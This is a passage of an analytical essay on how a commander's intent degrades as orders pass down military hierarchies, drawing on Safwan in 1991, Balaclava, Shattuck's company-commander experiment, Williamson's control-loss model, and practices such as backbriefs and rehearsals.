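At 2300 on 27 February, Schwarzkopf warned Yeosock that a cease-fire might begin at 0500. Yeosock knew that an order to stop had to pass through nine levels of command before it reached the sergeants doing the fighting. Third Army and VII Corps therefore allowed a margin, and the corps had stopped attacking by 0130. Subordinates had good reasons for adding this restriction, but it meant that the corps had to resume attacking when Schwarzkopf changed the time.

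| Time on 28 February | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0300 | Schwarzkopf tells Yeosock by telephone that the fighting will continue until 0800. They agree that troops will secure the junction. |
| 0330 | Third Army issues a written order for VII Corps to destroy enemy armoured vehicles and "seize the road junction". |
| 0406 | Franks, who has received his orders by telephone, tells his divisions to carry out the missions he gave them the evening before. The 1st Infantry Division takes this to mean attacking east. |
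| 0502 | The corps tells the division that it plans to send attack helicopters to the junction. It cancels them for fear of hitting the division's northernmost troops. |
| 0515 | The corps gives the division an extra sector that includes the junction. The corps's log has the division going west of a grid line, and the division's log has it staying east of the same line. |
| 0533 | The corps reports to Third Army that the division is about to move to the junction and block it. |
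| 0723 | A false report that American troops have fired on each other halts the attack, with no ground troops at the junction. |

The decisive change came between Third Army and VII Corps. Third Army wrote that the corps was to "seize" the junction, which means taking possession of it with troops on the ground. The corps's officers later described their task as interdicting the junction, which means stopping the enemy from using it, and helicopters can do that from a distance. Swain finds that Franks's actions fit that reading. Franks had been fighting for four days to destroy enemy forces, not to take ground, and the junction was the only place Third Army had told him to capture. He did not remember seeing the written order before the fighting stopped.

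More of the meaning was lost at the next handover. General Carter, Rhame's deputy, later wrote that the division had instructions to check an area east of the highway for escaping Iraqis, and that nobody had ordered it to seize the junction. Rhame was commanding from a tank and had no direct contact with Franks, so the two could not discuss it. The evening before, Franks had also wanted the division to be ready to turn north. The corps's log records a call to that effect, but the two division officers who should have known of it did not remember it, and Swain found no trace of it in the division's surviving records.

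Some of the purpose may also have been lost at the first step, when Schwarzkopf passed the task to Yeosock. Schwarzkopf wrote in his memoir that the junction mattered because it would help him control the Iraqi forces his troops had bypassed, and because Scud missiles were nearby. Swain thinks that Yeosock did not know all of this at 0300. If Franks had known the full purpose, he would have had reason to doubt that helicopters were enough.

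Schwarzkopf's headquarters then received a false report that the junction was secure, which hid the error. Staff officers at the corps or Third Army had probably confused a helicopter attack with a ground attack, although Swain calls the evidence inconclusive. The truth came out early on 1 March, after Schwarzkopf had chosen Safwan for cease-fire talks with the Iraqis. He accused Yeosock of wilful disobedience and demanded written explanations from him and Franks.

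The corrective order also changed on its way down. Iraqi troops were now in the area, and Schwarzkopf wanted them gone without a shot, although his men could fire back if attacked. Yeosock repeated the mission back to him: surround the Iraqis and make them withdraw or surrender, without offensive operations. But Rhame remembered being told to give them until 1600 to move or die. He took this literally and ordered a brigade commander, Colonel Moreno, to tell them that he would attack. Moreno gave them twenty extra minutes, and they left. The ban on offensive operations, which Schwarzkopf had stated and Yeosock had repeated, was lost at the next handover, although all of them were giving the matter their full attention.

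Writers also disagree about how clearly Schwarzkopf had expressed himself before the ground war. In Scace's view, Schwarzkopf's intent of November 1990 led VII Corps to plan a direct attack to destroy the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, but did not express what he really wanted. During the battle he pressed the corps to go faster, although it was ahead of schedule. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Pushing Them Out Back Door* (1993), by contrast, says Schwarzkopf had made Franks's objective perfectly clear, and faults the temperament of one of the armoured commanders. Both can be partly right, because an objective can be clear without specifying how quickly a subordinate must reach it.

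Schwarzkopf also sometimes skipped a level of command. He bypassed Yeosock and telephoned the commander of the other American corps about how far to advance on 24 February. A corps commander can then end up with different instructions from two superiors, neither of whom knows what the other has told him.

### Which losses can a reader notice?

Lucan could tell that something was missing from his order because he did not know which guns it referred to. He was right to ask, although the answer sent the brigade to the wrong place. Rhame had no such warning, because his instructions to attack east were clear and agreed with what he already knew. Someone could discover that "seize" had become "interdict" only by comparing Third Army's written order with what the corps was telling its divisions. Third Army's liaison officer at the corps's main headquarters had a copy of the order by 0455, while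 there was still time to act on it.

A subordinate reading an order can notice a missing purpose, a plan in place of a purpose, or an intent too long to follow. He can also notice that an order is late if it has a time on it, and that two superiors' orders conflict if he receives both. He is much less likely to notice that he and the writer understand a term differently, because it seems clear to both of them. He also cannot easily tell whether a restriction came from the senior commander or from somebody in between. If his superior has assumed knowledge that he lacks, whether he notices depends on what he can see. A company commander told to take "the bridge" will ask which one if he sees two, but he has no reason to ask if he can see only the wrong one.

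The hardest loss to notice is when a plausible but wrong purpose replaces the original. Suppose the brigade commander in the river crossing orders the battalion to seize the bridge "so that the enemy cannot use it", instead of "so that the division's tanks can cross by dawn". The order still has a task and a purpose, so a staff officer checking its format would pass it. Only someone who knew about the tanks would see the mistake. The battalion commander could then achieve the purpose he was given by blowing up the bridge, which would leave the tanks stranded.

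Even the commander who gave an order may not see until late, from the soldiers' movements, that it has been misunderstood. At Balaclava, Raglan knew which guns he meant and was watching from above, but at first he could not tell from the Light Brigade's direction that anything was wrong. The Victorian Web points out that the first few hundred yards of the advance were the same whether the brigade was heading for the guns on the heights or those at the end of the valley.

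## How much of the intent survives?

Balaclava and Safwan are well known because the orders went wrong, so they cannot show how often a commander's intent gets through. Lawrence Shattuck, a U.S. Army officer and psychologist, tested this in the 1990s. He gave four ordinary battalions an order, upset the plan, and compared what the company commanders decided with what their battalion commander wanted. The decisions matched about half the time by the battalion commanders' count, and about a third of the time by Shattuck's.

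### Shattuck's experiment

*Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) treats an army as one of several systems, including air traffic control and nuclear power stations, in which a distant supervisor works through people on the spot. The plan often does not fit the situation those people meet. Woods and two colleagues had earlier studied technicians who worked with an expert system, a program that told them what to do, and found that the correct solution departed from the prescribed steps in 78 percent of cases. Armies are a good place to study what people do when the plan does not fit, because senior commanders write their intent down, whereas in most other systems people have to guess it from the procedures.

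Two tank battalions, a mechanised infantry battalion and a cavalry squadron took part, each with its real commander and four of his company commanders. The experiment went as follows:

1. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write the battalion's order, including his intent.
2. The company commanders had another week to write their own orders, which they then briefed back to him.
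3. Shattuck read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their task, but the battalion commander's wider aim was still within reach. In the other, they had completed it easily and had to decide what to do next.
4. The battalion commander said what he would expect each company commander to do.
5. Each company commander thought aloud on video about what he would do.
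6. The battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether each decision matched his own.

The company commanders did not know the study was about intent and thought they were practising how to write orders. Shattuck judged that the battalion commander's statement of intent contained enough information to deal with both reports.

Sixteen company commanders received two reports each and made 32 decisions in total. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of them as matches. Shattuck then excluded six of these. In three cases, the company commander had decided to stay where he was, as the battalion commander wanted, but only because he had misread the information. In the other three, the battalion commander had accepted a decision substantially different from his own because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines".

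| Which decisions count as matches | Matches out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All that the battalion commanders accepted | 17 | 53% |
| The same, without three that matched by luck | 14 | 44% |
| The same, also without three that differed in substance | 11 | 34% |

Writers who cite the experiment often give only the last figure. The correction for luck is easy to defend if the aim is to measure understanding, because a man who misreads the report but happens to be right has not understood his commander. The correction for substance is harder to defend, because it overrules the one person who knew the intent.

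All three figures are also imprecise. For 11 out of 32, a simple 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 20 to 52 percent. Even that is too narrow, because it treats the decisions as independent, when each company commander made two of them and one man in each battalion judged all eight. If decisions within a battalion are moderately correlated, at 0.2, the 32 decisions contain about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 15 to 61 percent. The experiment is good evidence that misunderstanding was common in these four battalions, but it is consistent both with an army in which a quarter of such decisions match and with one in which half do.

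### What the company commanders did differently

In the recordings, the company commanders whose decisions matched their battalion commander's began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the statement of intent in the battalion's order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting.

Those who did not match generally never mentioned the intent. They failed in several ways:

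- One decided to move his company to a new position, although there was not enough time. The enemy would have caught it in the flank on the way.
- A few would not act until they had more information.
- Some had been told where the enemy was but did not take it into account.
- Some kept to their assigned mission after an event on a neighbouring part of the battlefield had put the battalion's whole aim at risk.
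- In some cases the battalion and company commanders disagreed about what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant.

Only the last of these is clearly a failure to communicate. A company commander who misjudges how long a move will take may understand the intent and still choose a bad way to carry it out. Shattuck's percentages therefore include tactical mistakes as well as failures to communicate the intent, and a clearer statement from the battalion commander would not have prevented all of these errors.

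The recordings also don't show that consulting the intent caused the better decisions. More capable officers may have been more likely both to consult it and to decide well. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and those who had served longest did not match them more often. But with only sixteen company commanders, Shattuck could have detected only a large effect.

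### The commander's solution, or any solution within his intent?

The most important objection to the experiment is about what counted as a match. In *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (2009), the Canadian defence scientist Stewart points out that the battalion commanders compared each decision with the course of action they had in mind, and did not have to say whether it fell within their intent. Stewart suspects that some of the 15 rejected decisions were within it.

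He takes the contrast in his title from the American scholars David Alberts and Richard Hayes. In a problem-solving approach to command, the superior gives substantial guidance on how to reach the objective, and a good subordinate arrives at the solution the superior expects. In a problem-bounding approach, the superior describes the objective in general terms, sets limits, and accepts any solution within them. Alberts and Hayes associated the first approach with the U.S. Army and the second with the British, whose directives they thought were often a third as detailed.

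The collapsed bridge in the river crossing example shows how the choice can affect the result. Suppose the brigade commander, asked what he expects of the battalion, says it should secure the ford. The battalion commander, asked separately, says he would hold both banks at the old site so that engineers can lay a floating bridge there. If the engineers can finish before dawn, either plan gets the tanks across in time. Shattuck's method would still record a mismatch, even though the battalion commander understands what the crossing is for.

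Shattuck and Woods's view of intent is closer to Stewart's than their research method suggests. They observed that the battalion commanders' statements often included a very specific method, amounting to a single path from the start of the operation to its end. Such a path doesn't help a subordinate who meets an unforeseen obstacle. They argue that a statement of intent should define a space of acceptable solutions within which the subordinate is free to choose. However, their scoring compared each decision with only one solution in that space.

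If fidelity means serving the superior's purpose within his limits, the three answers "along the right lines" should count, which gives 14 matches, or 44 percent. Adding all 15 rejected decisions would give 29, or 91 percent, but that is much too generous because some of them, such as moving a company into a flank attack or ignoring a threat to the whole battalion, did not serve the superior's purpose. The share of faithful decisions is probably between these two figures, and finding it would require reviewing the recordings with a different question.

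Stewart acknowledges, however, that requiring a close match helps coordination. A company commander can plan around his neighbours if he knows that they will do what the battalion commander would have done, but not if each picks a different acceptable solution. Whether 34 percent is the relevant figure depends on how closely the companies had to act together.

### What commanders put in the statement

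Subordinates can recognise several acceptable solutions only if they know what the operation is for. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues examined 35 statements of intent that American brigades and battalions had written during exercises at the National Training Center in California, and sorted each passage into one of seven kinds of content. All but one of the statements described the desired outcome, but only 8 gave any higher-level goal. More than a third of the content described the plan, which the order already set out elsewhere.

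The 35 statements are consistent with two explanations for the missing goals. Klein suggested that the exercise itself might be the cause, because no division or corps took part and commanders had no real superior's plan to refer to. Stewart's explanation is that a subordinate with little freedom to choose his method has little need to know the wider purpose.

Stewart compares them with two surveys. P. J. Murphy asked 76 Australian army officers to rate the importance of Klein's categories of content, plus one that Australian experts had added. J. J. Molloy and colleagues asked 103 British service personnel, nearly all from the army, to list what a statement of intent should contain and say how much each item mattered. The ranks below are Stewart's, and he had to decide which British answers matched Klein's categories.

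| Content | American statements | Australian officers | British personnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Picture of the desired outcome | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Purpose, or higher-level goals | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Sequence of the plan | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Limits and other considerations | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Outcomes to avoid | 8 | 8 | not mentioned |

Stewart sees some support here for the view that Americans use intent to prescribe a solution, while the British and Australians use it to set boundaries. The low American rank for purpose fits this view, but the rest of the table fits it poorly. All three groups put the plan third or fourth, and the British put it above purpose. They also ranked limits lower than the Americans did, though one would expect the opposite if they used intent mainly to set boundaries.

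The three studies also measured different things. Klein counted what commanders wrote in exercises, while Murphy and Molloy asked people what they thought commanders should write. An American officer surveyed might well have placed purpose near the top, and a tired British officer writing an order might have left it out. Stewart recognised this and wanted researchers to repeat Klein's count with British and Australian orders, and the surveys with Americans.

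Firth, a British major, makes a more direct comparison in *United in Fact?*, a thesis written at an American staff college. According to Stewart, Firth asked 30 British and 30 American army officers whether the task they had received, its purpose, or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them as commanders. More than 80 percent of the British officers chose the intent, and none chose the task. Among the Americans, 40 percent chose the intent, and the rest divided about equally between the task and the purpose.

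The difference is unlikely to be due to chance in groups of this size, but its meaning is uncertain. If American statements of intent usually repeat the plan, as Klein's count suggests, American officers who chose the task may have done so because they expected to learn more from it. The two groups would then have understood "intent" differently and so answered different questions.

### Other ways of measuring it

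Some researchers have tried to test understanding without requiring a single solution. Stewart reviewed their work in a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), an international collection of papers by defence researchers. In the simplest method he describes, proposed by Geoffrey Hone and two colleagues, the senior commander answers one question about orders written one or two levels below him: "Do these orders use the available forces to best serve my intent?" This leaves room for solutions the commander had not thought of. The method had not been tried when Stewart wrote.

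Murphy had used a different method during an Australian army experiment in 2000. He gave brigade commanders and their subordinates a one-sentence description of an unexpected event and four possible reactions, and asked each person to rank the reactions by how well they fitted the brigade commander's intent. The experiment had too few participants for formal analysis, but in one case three subordinate commanders largely agreed with one another and disagreed with their superior. They could have coordinated their actions easily and still have done something he did not want, so agreement among subordinates is not evidence that they have understood their commander's intent.

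A larger test took place during a multinational exercise whose headquarters was spread over several countries. On four days, staff members read statements about the intent of the exercise commander, an American major general, and marked each one true or false. The commander had helped to write the statements and chose which ones to use. Philip Farrell analysed part of the data and found that participants were right 70 percent of the time.

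That score of 70 percent is much higher than Shattuck's result, but somebody who guesses on a true-or-false test will be right half the time. If people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew about 40 percent of the answers and guessed the other 60. The task was also easier than Shattuck's in one respect, because people only had to recognise a correct statement, not make a decision that follows from it.

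Andrew Leggatt, who analysed the same exercise, found that the teams closest to the commander in the organisation did best because they were better at rejecting false statements; all the teams were about equally good at recognising true ones. Stewart suggests that this is because commanders write down what they want but rarely what they do not want, so a reader needs some grasp of the implicit intent to see that a plausible statement is wrong. Klein's count agrees with the point about what commanders write down, since only 5 of the 35 American statements of intent mentioned an outcome to avoid.

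Physical distance from the commander made no difference in Leggatt's analysis, except that staff in countries where English was not the first language scored lower. They were just as confident as the others, so they did not know they had missed something and had no reason to ask.

Better equipment does not reliably help. In a joint American and Singaporean experiment that Stewart also reviews, some teams had basic command tools and others had more sophisticated ones. The researchers expected the teams with sophisticated tools to be better at telling true statements about the intent from false ones, but the teams with basic tools did better.

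A later study, *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014), tested whether discussion helps subordinates understand their leader's intent. It involved 166 American soldiers in 49 small teams. Each team's leader spent 45 to 75 minutes discussing two invented situations with the subordinates, one tactical and one social, asking what they would do, why, and what they would do if some detail changed. Questionnaires before and after the discussion measured how closely the subordinates' answers matched the leader's. The match improved by more than chance would explain, and 70 percent of participants said they had learned something about their leader's intent.

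The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the questionnaire a second time, or from an hour's conversation on any subject. The researchers had also put some of the teams together for the session from strangers, who have the most to learn about each other. Orvis and colleagues measured agreement on a questionnaire the same day. They did not test whether subordinates later made different decisions, which is what Shattuck had measured.

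### From one handover to five

Each of these studies covers a single handover or headquarters. If some of the intent is lost at each of the five handovers between a division commander and a tank crew, the total loss could be large even when every commander does well.

The economist Oliver Williamson gave this idea a mathematical form in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), which sought to explain why firms do not grow without limit. He started from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a text or a drawing along a chain, each working from the previous person's version. In one, a drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat after eighteen people had copied it. Those who passed on texts often believed they had kept everything important. Williamson argued that a hierarchy works in much the same way, so that instructions change on the way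 down and information changes on the way up. This happens even if everybody wants the same thing, and it gets worse if they do not.

In his model, a subordinate carries out a fraction *a* of his superior's intentions, where *a* is less than 1. His own subordinates carry out the same fraction of what he passes on, so *aⁿ* of the original intent remains after *n* handovers. If *a* is 0.9, about 0.59 remains after five handovers.

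| Kept at each handover | After one | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

After five handovers, about 90 percent of the intent reaches the crew if each handover loses 2 percent of what remains, but only half does if each loses 13 percent.

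Williamson's limit on the size of firms follows from this. If every manager has *s* subordinates, a new level at the bottom multiplies the workforce by *s* but the useful work by only *a* × *s*. The wage bill therefore grows faster than output, and at some point another level costs more than it earns. If *a* is 0.9, the division's 1,024 vehicle crews do as much for the division commander's purpose as about 605 perfectly directed crews would.

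An army could reduce the loss by removing levels. If every commander had 32 subordinates instead of four, a division commander could reach 1,024 crews in two handovers, which at 0.9 each would keep 0.81 of the intent. But a commander with 32 subordinates has an eighth of the time for each, so *a* will fall. The flatter army keeps more of the intent only if each handover still keeps more than 0.77.

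Williamson assumed that *a* is the same at every level and that nobody makes up for what others have lost. Later researchers relaxed both assumptions. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates the model for organisations with between 3 and 11 levels, and examines cases where control worsens from one level to the next. It also adds possible remedies, including mentoring and a parallel hierarchy.

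Even simple checking can greatly reduce the loss of intent. Suppose each handover would lose 10 percent of the intent, but superior and subordinate talk the order through and catch 70 percent of the errors before anybody acts. Each handover then loses only 3 percent, and after five handovers about 86 percent of the intent survives instead of 59 percent. Both the 10 percent loss and the 70 percent catch rate are invented for illustration, and no study has measured either for a real chain of command from division to crew.

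### Why Shattuck's figure does not compound

Shattuck found that 34 percent of decisions matched after one handover, but for several reasons it is wrong to compound that rate over the five handovers in this model. The result would be 0.34⁵, or less than half of one percent, and a division commander could expect about five of his 1,024 crews to do what he wanted. Even the battalion commanders' own figure of 53 percent would leave only about 4 percent, and no army could operate at either rate.

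One difference between Shattuck's figure and Williamson's *a* is that Shattuck's is a success rate for difficult decisions, while *a* is a fraction of everything the superior wants, including the easy parts. Shattuck wanted to see what company commanders did when their orders no longer told them what to do, so he tested them only with situation reports chosen to disrupt the plan. Most of what a company does in an operation follows directly from the order. A company that has to be at a road junction by 0400 will usually go there without anybody having to interpret the intent.

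The errors are not independent either. Raising 0.9 to the fifth power assumes that each handover has the same odds of error, whatever happened at the others. But the levels of one chain share training, vocabulary and habits, and some chains are much better than others. Suppose half of all chains keep 0.98 of the intent at each handover and the other half keep 0.82, so that the average is still 0.9. After five handovers the good chains keep 0.90 and the poor ones 0.37, which averages 0.64 rather than the 0.59 that the simple calculation gives. Errors can also be concentrated at one point. Once VII Corps had turned "seize" into "interdict" at Safwan, a division that followed the corps's instructions perfectly would still have left the junction unoccupied.

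Subordinates can also correct what they receive, but a company commander in Shattuck's experiment had less opportunity to do so than he would have in the field. The battalion commander saw his decision afterwards, on a recording. In an operation, a company commander who radios that he is staying where he is may get an immediate reply telling him to move.

A commander may even recover part of the intent that the level above him has lost. If the brigade commander in the river crossing gives the battalion the wrong purpose for seizing the bridge, the division commander's intent is still in paragraph 1 of the same order. A battalion commander who reads both can notice the conflict and ask about it. If he gets the right answer, his order to his companies will be closer to the division commander's intent than the order he received. This cannot happen in Williamson's model, because multiplying by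 a fraction below 1 can only make the result smaller.

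## How do armies keep the intent intact?

In Williamson's model, nobody corrects an order as it passes down the chain of command. Real armies try to. Some of their practices check a particular order, while others prepare people years before they receive one.

| Practice | When it happens | Loss it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Two-levels-up rule | When a subordinate reads the order | His superior has changed or dropped the purpose. |
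| Confirmation brief | Right after the order | He has misheard or misread the order. |
| Backbrief | While he is planning | He knows the purpose, but his plan will not achieve it. |
| Rehearsal | After he has issued his own order | Two units have sensible plans that do not fit together. |
| Liaison officer or observer | Throughout | One headquarters assumes knowledge that another lacks. |
| Shared vocabulary | Years earlier | Two people understand a term differently. |
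| Common training | Months or years earlier | The subordinate does not know what his commander leaves unsaid. |

### Reading two levels up

British doctrine, which Stewart quotes, has the same rule as the American army and adds that officers and non-commissioned officers should train to command at least one level above their own.

The rule lets a commander check his superior's work. If the brigade commander in the river crossing has misunderstood the division's purpose, the battalion commander can notice because he has both the division and brigade intents. If he misses the error, B Company's commander cannot find it by comparing intents, because his order contains only the brigade and battalion intents, and both include the mistake. Nobody further down has the division's intent either.

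Reading a second intent takes a minute or two. A third would give the company commander another chance to catch the error, but also more to remember. The check fails if the senior commander never wrote down a purpose, as in most of the American statements Klein examined.

### Confirmation briefs and backbriefs

In a confirmation brief, a subordinate who has just received an order tells his superior what he has understood. According to *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, a 1998 newsletter from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, he should cover the commander's intent, his own task and purpose, and how his unit's mission relates to the others. Suppose B Company's commander says that he will block the east road "so that the enemy cannot escape". He has the right task and place but the wrong purpose, and he would point his guns at the bridge instead of away from it. The battalion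 commander can correct him in one sentence.

*I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me*, in *Chief Executive*, describes these briefs as taking only a few minutes per subordinate, usually while the others listen. If each brief takes five minutes, a headquarters with four subordinates needs 20 minutes, and the five handovers between division and crew take a total of an hour and 40 minutes.

Having a subordinate repeat an order back checks only one handover. After the Gulf War cease-fire, Yeosock accurately repeated Schwarzkopf's ban on offensive operations back to him, but the ban still disappeared at the next level. A subordinate can also repeat an order without understanding what it requires of him.

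In a backbrief, the superior tests that understanding by asking the subordinate how he will carry out the order. B Company's commander might state his purpose perfectly and then plan a roadblock so close to the bridge that enemy tanks could still fire on it. His superior would miss the problem in the confirmation brief but catch it in the backbrief. The superior may also discover that his own plan is at fault. To be useful, the backbrief must come after the subordinate has a plan but before changing it would waste his unit's work.

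*Backbriefs*, an appendix of guidance for American commanders on planning artillery and other fire support, warns that backbriefs reveal fewer problems than hands-on rehearsals do. Even so, many battalion-sized forces used them as their only form of rehearsal.

### Rehearsals

In a rehearsal, several commanders act out their plans together after each has issued his own order. They often use a model of the ground. A staff officer moves the enemy, and each commander in turn moves his unit and explains what it will do. The river-crossing battalion might discover this way that C Company will still be firing at the far bank when A Company arrives there, because nobody has set a signal for C Company to stop. Each company's plan serves its purpose, so the battalion commander could easily miss the conflict in separate backbriefs.

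The Center for Army Lessons Learned describes six rehearsal techniques, ranging from a full-dress rehearsal with every soldier and vehicle to leaders talking through the plan over a map or by radio. A full-dress rehearsal produces the best understanding, but it takes the most time and is the easiest for the enemy to notice. The enemy can also intercept rehearsals held by radio.

The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Rehearsal Scripts* allows one and a half to two hours for a brigade or battalion rehearsal. Supply and artillery rehearsals each need another hour to an hour and a half. If every headquarters in the river-crossing force uses a third of the available time, the brigade can rehearse from 2000 to 2200, after its battalions have issued their orders, and the battalions can follow from 2215 to 0015. That leaves the companies and platoons 2 hours and 45 minutes before they move, all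 of it in the dark, although the Center wants small units to rehearse in daylight first. If the battalion runs half an hour late, all four companies lose half an hour of that time.

The order in which units rehearse is another compromise. Starting at the top makes the timetable easier to manage, but subordinates arrive without having tested their own plans. Starting at the bottom lets them describe their actions more accurately, but the brigade may later change what they have practised.

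The main evidence for rehearsals is the experience of people who have used them. Commanders from the Gulf War and the 1989 invasion of Panama credited rehearsals with reducing confusion and exposing problems in advance. But observers at exercises saw many rehearsals that accomplished much less. The Center for Army Lessons Learned reported that the battalion-level rehearsal was often just a briefing by the commander or his operations officer, and rarely got the units to act together. Some staffs used it to do the analysis they had skipped during planning, which led to multiple changes. None of these accounts measures how many errors a good rehearsal catches.

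### Liaison officers and observers

A liaison officer represents his commander at another headquarters. He attends its planning meetings, explains what his own side wants and what it can do, and may speak directly to the commander there. He remains under the command of the headquarters that sent him, and the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Guide to Liaison Function* says both commanders must have special confidence in him. His own headquarters gives up a capable officer it could use elsewhere.

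At Balaclava, a trusted officer beside Lucan could have told him which guns Raglan meant. But having the right document is not enough. Third Army's liaison officer at VII Corps had the Safwan order in time, and the troops still did not reach the junction that morning.

A senior commander can also send observers who report directly to him. The historian Martin van Creveld called such people a "directed telescope". Field Marshal Montgomery used a group of young officers this way in 1944 and 1945, sending them to the front by day and hearing their reports in the evening. By asking B Company's commander why he was blocking the road, an observer from division headquarters could find an error that the company had no way of seeing.

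This can damage trust if subordinates see the observers as spies, and it creates a second chain of command if observers start giving instructions. The Center for Army Lessons Learned does give them some authority in one case: while the commander attends the main effort's rehearsal, he can send his operations officer and senior sergeant to the other rehearsals with power to adjust the plan. That settles problems on the spot, but only if they tell everyone else what they changed.

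### Shared words and common training

The U.S. Army relies on doctrine to give people who have never met a common language and a basic level of trust, so even a hastily assembled force can work together. A unit's standing procedures go further, and they allowed Captain Decker to keep his warning order to a few sentences. Schools and units spend time teaching doctrine and procedures in advance, which saves commanders time when they are in a hurry.

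The terms for these practices have changed over time and differ between services. The Center for Army Lessons Learned used "backbrief" in a 1991 newsletter to mean subordinates repeating what the commander wants and why, but called this a "confirmation brief" in its 1998 newsletter. Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose* includes the subordinate's plan in the confirmation brief, while the Army leaves the plan for the backbrief, so a soldier and a Marine could agree to hold a confirmation brief and prepare for different discussions.

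"Mission command" also came to mean several things. Heath Major's *Mission Command: Making it Work at Battalion Level* (2013), a study by a U.S. Army captain, uses the term for a philosophy, a system of people and equipment, and a staff function, as Army doctrine then did. In 2019 the Army restricted the term to an approach to command because groups of leaders had come to expect different things from it.

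Major thinks that mission command is hardest to practise inside a battalion. A brigade commander and his battalion commanders have similar amounts of experience, but a battalion commander has far more than his staff and company commanders. Major argues that a battalion commander and his subordinates can close this gap by training together and then discussing what went wrong. His argument is plausible, but it rests on his professional judgement.

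In Shattuck's small experiment, company commanders who had served longer under their battalion commander did not match his decisions more often, which gives little support to the idea that time together is enough to build a shared understanding. They may have spent those months together without discussing how he made decisions.

### Imparting presence

Shattuck, in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, recommends making that discussion deliberate. By "imparting presence" he means teaching subordinates to decide as their commander would if he could see what they see. The commander starts on his first day by making clear what he values, and rewards people accordingly. He sets limits on what subordinates may do, often asks what they have understood, and gives more freedom to those who can use it.

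He also explains how he reaches his decisions. If the battalion commander in the river crossing tells his company commanders why he rejected the boats, they learn how much risk he will accept to save time and can use this in situations he has not foreseen.

Shattuck turned the procedure from his experiment into a training exercise. The unit's second-in-command takes the researcher's place and writes three to five situation reports instead of two. The commander thinks aloud on video, as his subordinates do. He then watches all the recordings with them instead of judging their answers alone, and the second-in-command leads a discussion of the differences.

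The officers' reasoning matters more than their answers, because two officers may choose the same action while understanding a doctrinal term differently. One may also want more information than the other before acting, or rely too heavily on the written order. The second-inommand looks for these differences, and for officers who put freedom of action too far ahead of coordination, or the reverse. The exercise needs only a camera and a television, and a unit can add it to training it has already planned.

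Shattuck predicts a dramatic improvement in units whose members can speak openly. The four battalion commanders in his experiment said they had learned a lot, but he did not test their units again. The closest measurement comes from the questionnaire study by Orvis and colleagues, which did not test later decisions either.

Stewart raises a different objection, that subordinates who learn to think like their commander will coordinate well but may stop looking for solutions he would not have considered. If the commander has misjudged the enemy, they are more likely to make the same mistake.

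### The case for leaving the method open

Armies also disagree about how much of the method an order should fix. Alberts and Hayes, whose comparison Stewart uses, put the Israeli army and the German army of the Second World War at one end of a range, with little central control, and the Chinese and former Soviet armies at the other, with regular, detailed orders from the centre. The British and Americans are in between.

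A German commander practising *Auftragstaktik* gave his subordinate a goal, the means to achieve it and a time limit. The subordinate had to act on what he saw, even if this contradicted earlier instructions. Stewart repeats a story about a Prussian major who excused a tactical error by saying he had followed orders. Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had made him a major in the belief that he would know when not to obey.

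One argument for this freedom is that a senior commander cannot know everything his subordinates can see, and some of what they report will be out of date by the time he hears it. Asking him for a decision also takes time. If the river-crossing crew had to ask the brigade commander what to do about the trucks heading for the ford, the question would pass up through four levels and the answer back down through the same four. At five minutes a level, that would take 40 of the 90 minutes left before dawn. The U.S. Army was already telling commanders in its 1905 regulations to avoid detailed instructions if the situation might change before an order arrived.

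Knowing the intent matters even more when subordinates lose contact with their commander. Matthew Fontaine, the chief intelligence officer of an American division, expects this to be common in a large war. Writing in *Military Intelligence* (2024), he points out that enemies can jam communications, and that a headquarters that transmits risks revealing its position to long-range weapons. If the headquarters is destroyed, a subordinate with only a list of tasks can continue until he finishes them or meets something they don't cover. Knowing the intent lets him continue beyond that point.

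Giving subordinates freedom to act also gives senior commanders time to think ahead. General David Perkins, who led a brigade in the American advance on Baghdad in 2003, credited the success of the armoured raids into the city to his superiors' clear intent and trust. He also stressed that they accepted responsibility for the risks. He took part in that success, so he is not a neutral witness, but subordinates have little reason to use their judgement if they expect to be punished whenever they are wrong.

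### The case for prescribing it

Some operations work only if several units do particular things at particular times. The U.S. Army gives breaching obstacles, landing troops from helicopters, and crossing rivers as examples of operations that may need tighter control. If each battalion in the river crossing chose its own time to drive onto the bridge, the whole division could get stuck there, even if every battalion commander understood that the tanks had to cross by dawn.

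Moshe Dayan commanded the Israeli army in its 1956 Sinai campaign. He gave his commanders a direction and a deadline for reaching the Suez Canal, and told them not to ask for reinforcements. This gave them great freedom, but he lost most of his ability to influence the battle. At one point a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later concluded that without firm control, there had been no limit to what could go wrong.

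Detailed command also suits subordinates who are not ready to choose their own methods. The Soviet army, for example, relied heavily on conscripts who served for about two years. In that time, it could teach them drills more easily than it could develop the judgement that German officers had spent careers acquiring. Soldiers may also want detailed orders, especially when the risks are high. Stewart observes that people come to expect close direction unless they have trained to work without it, so if a commander suddenly stops giving it, they may hesitate instead of taking the initiative.

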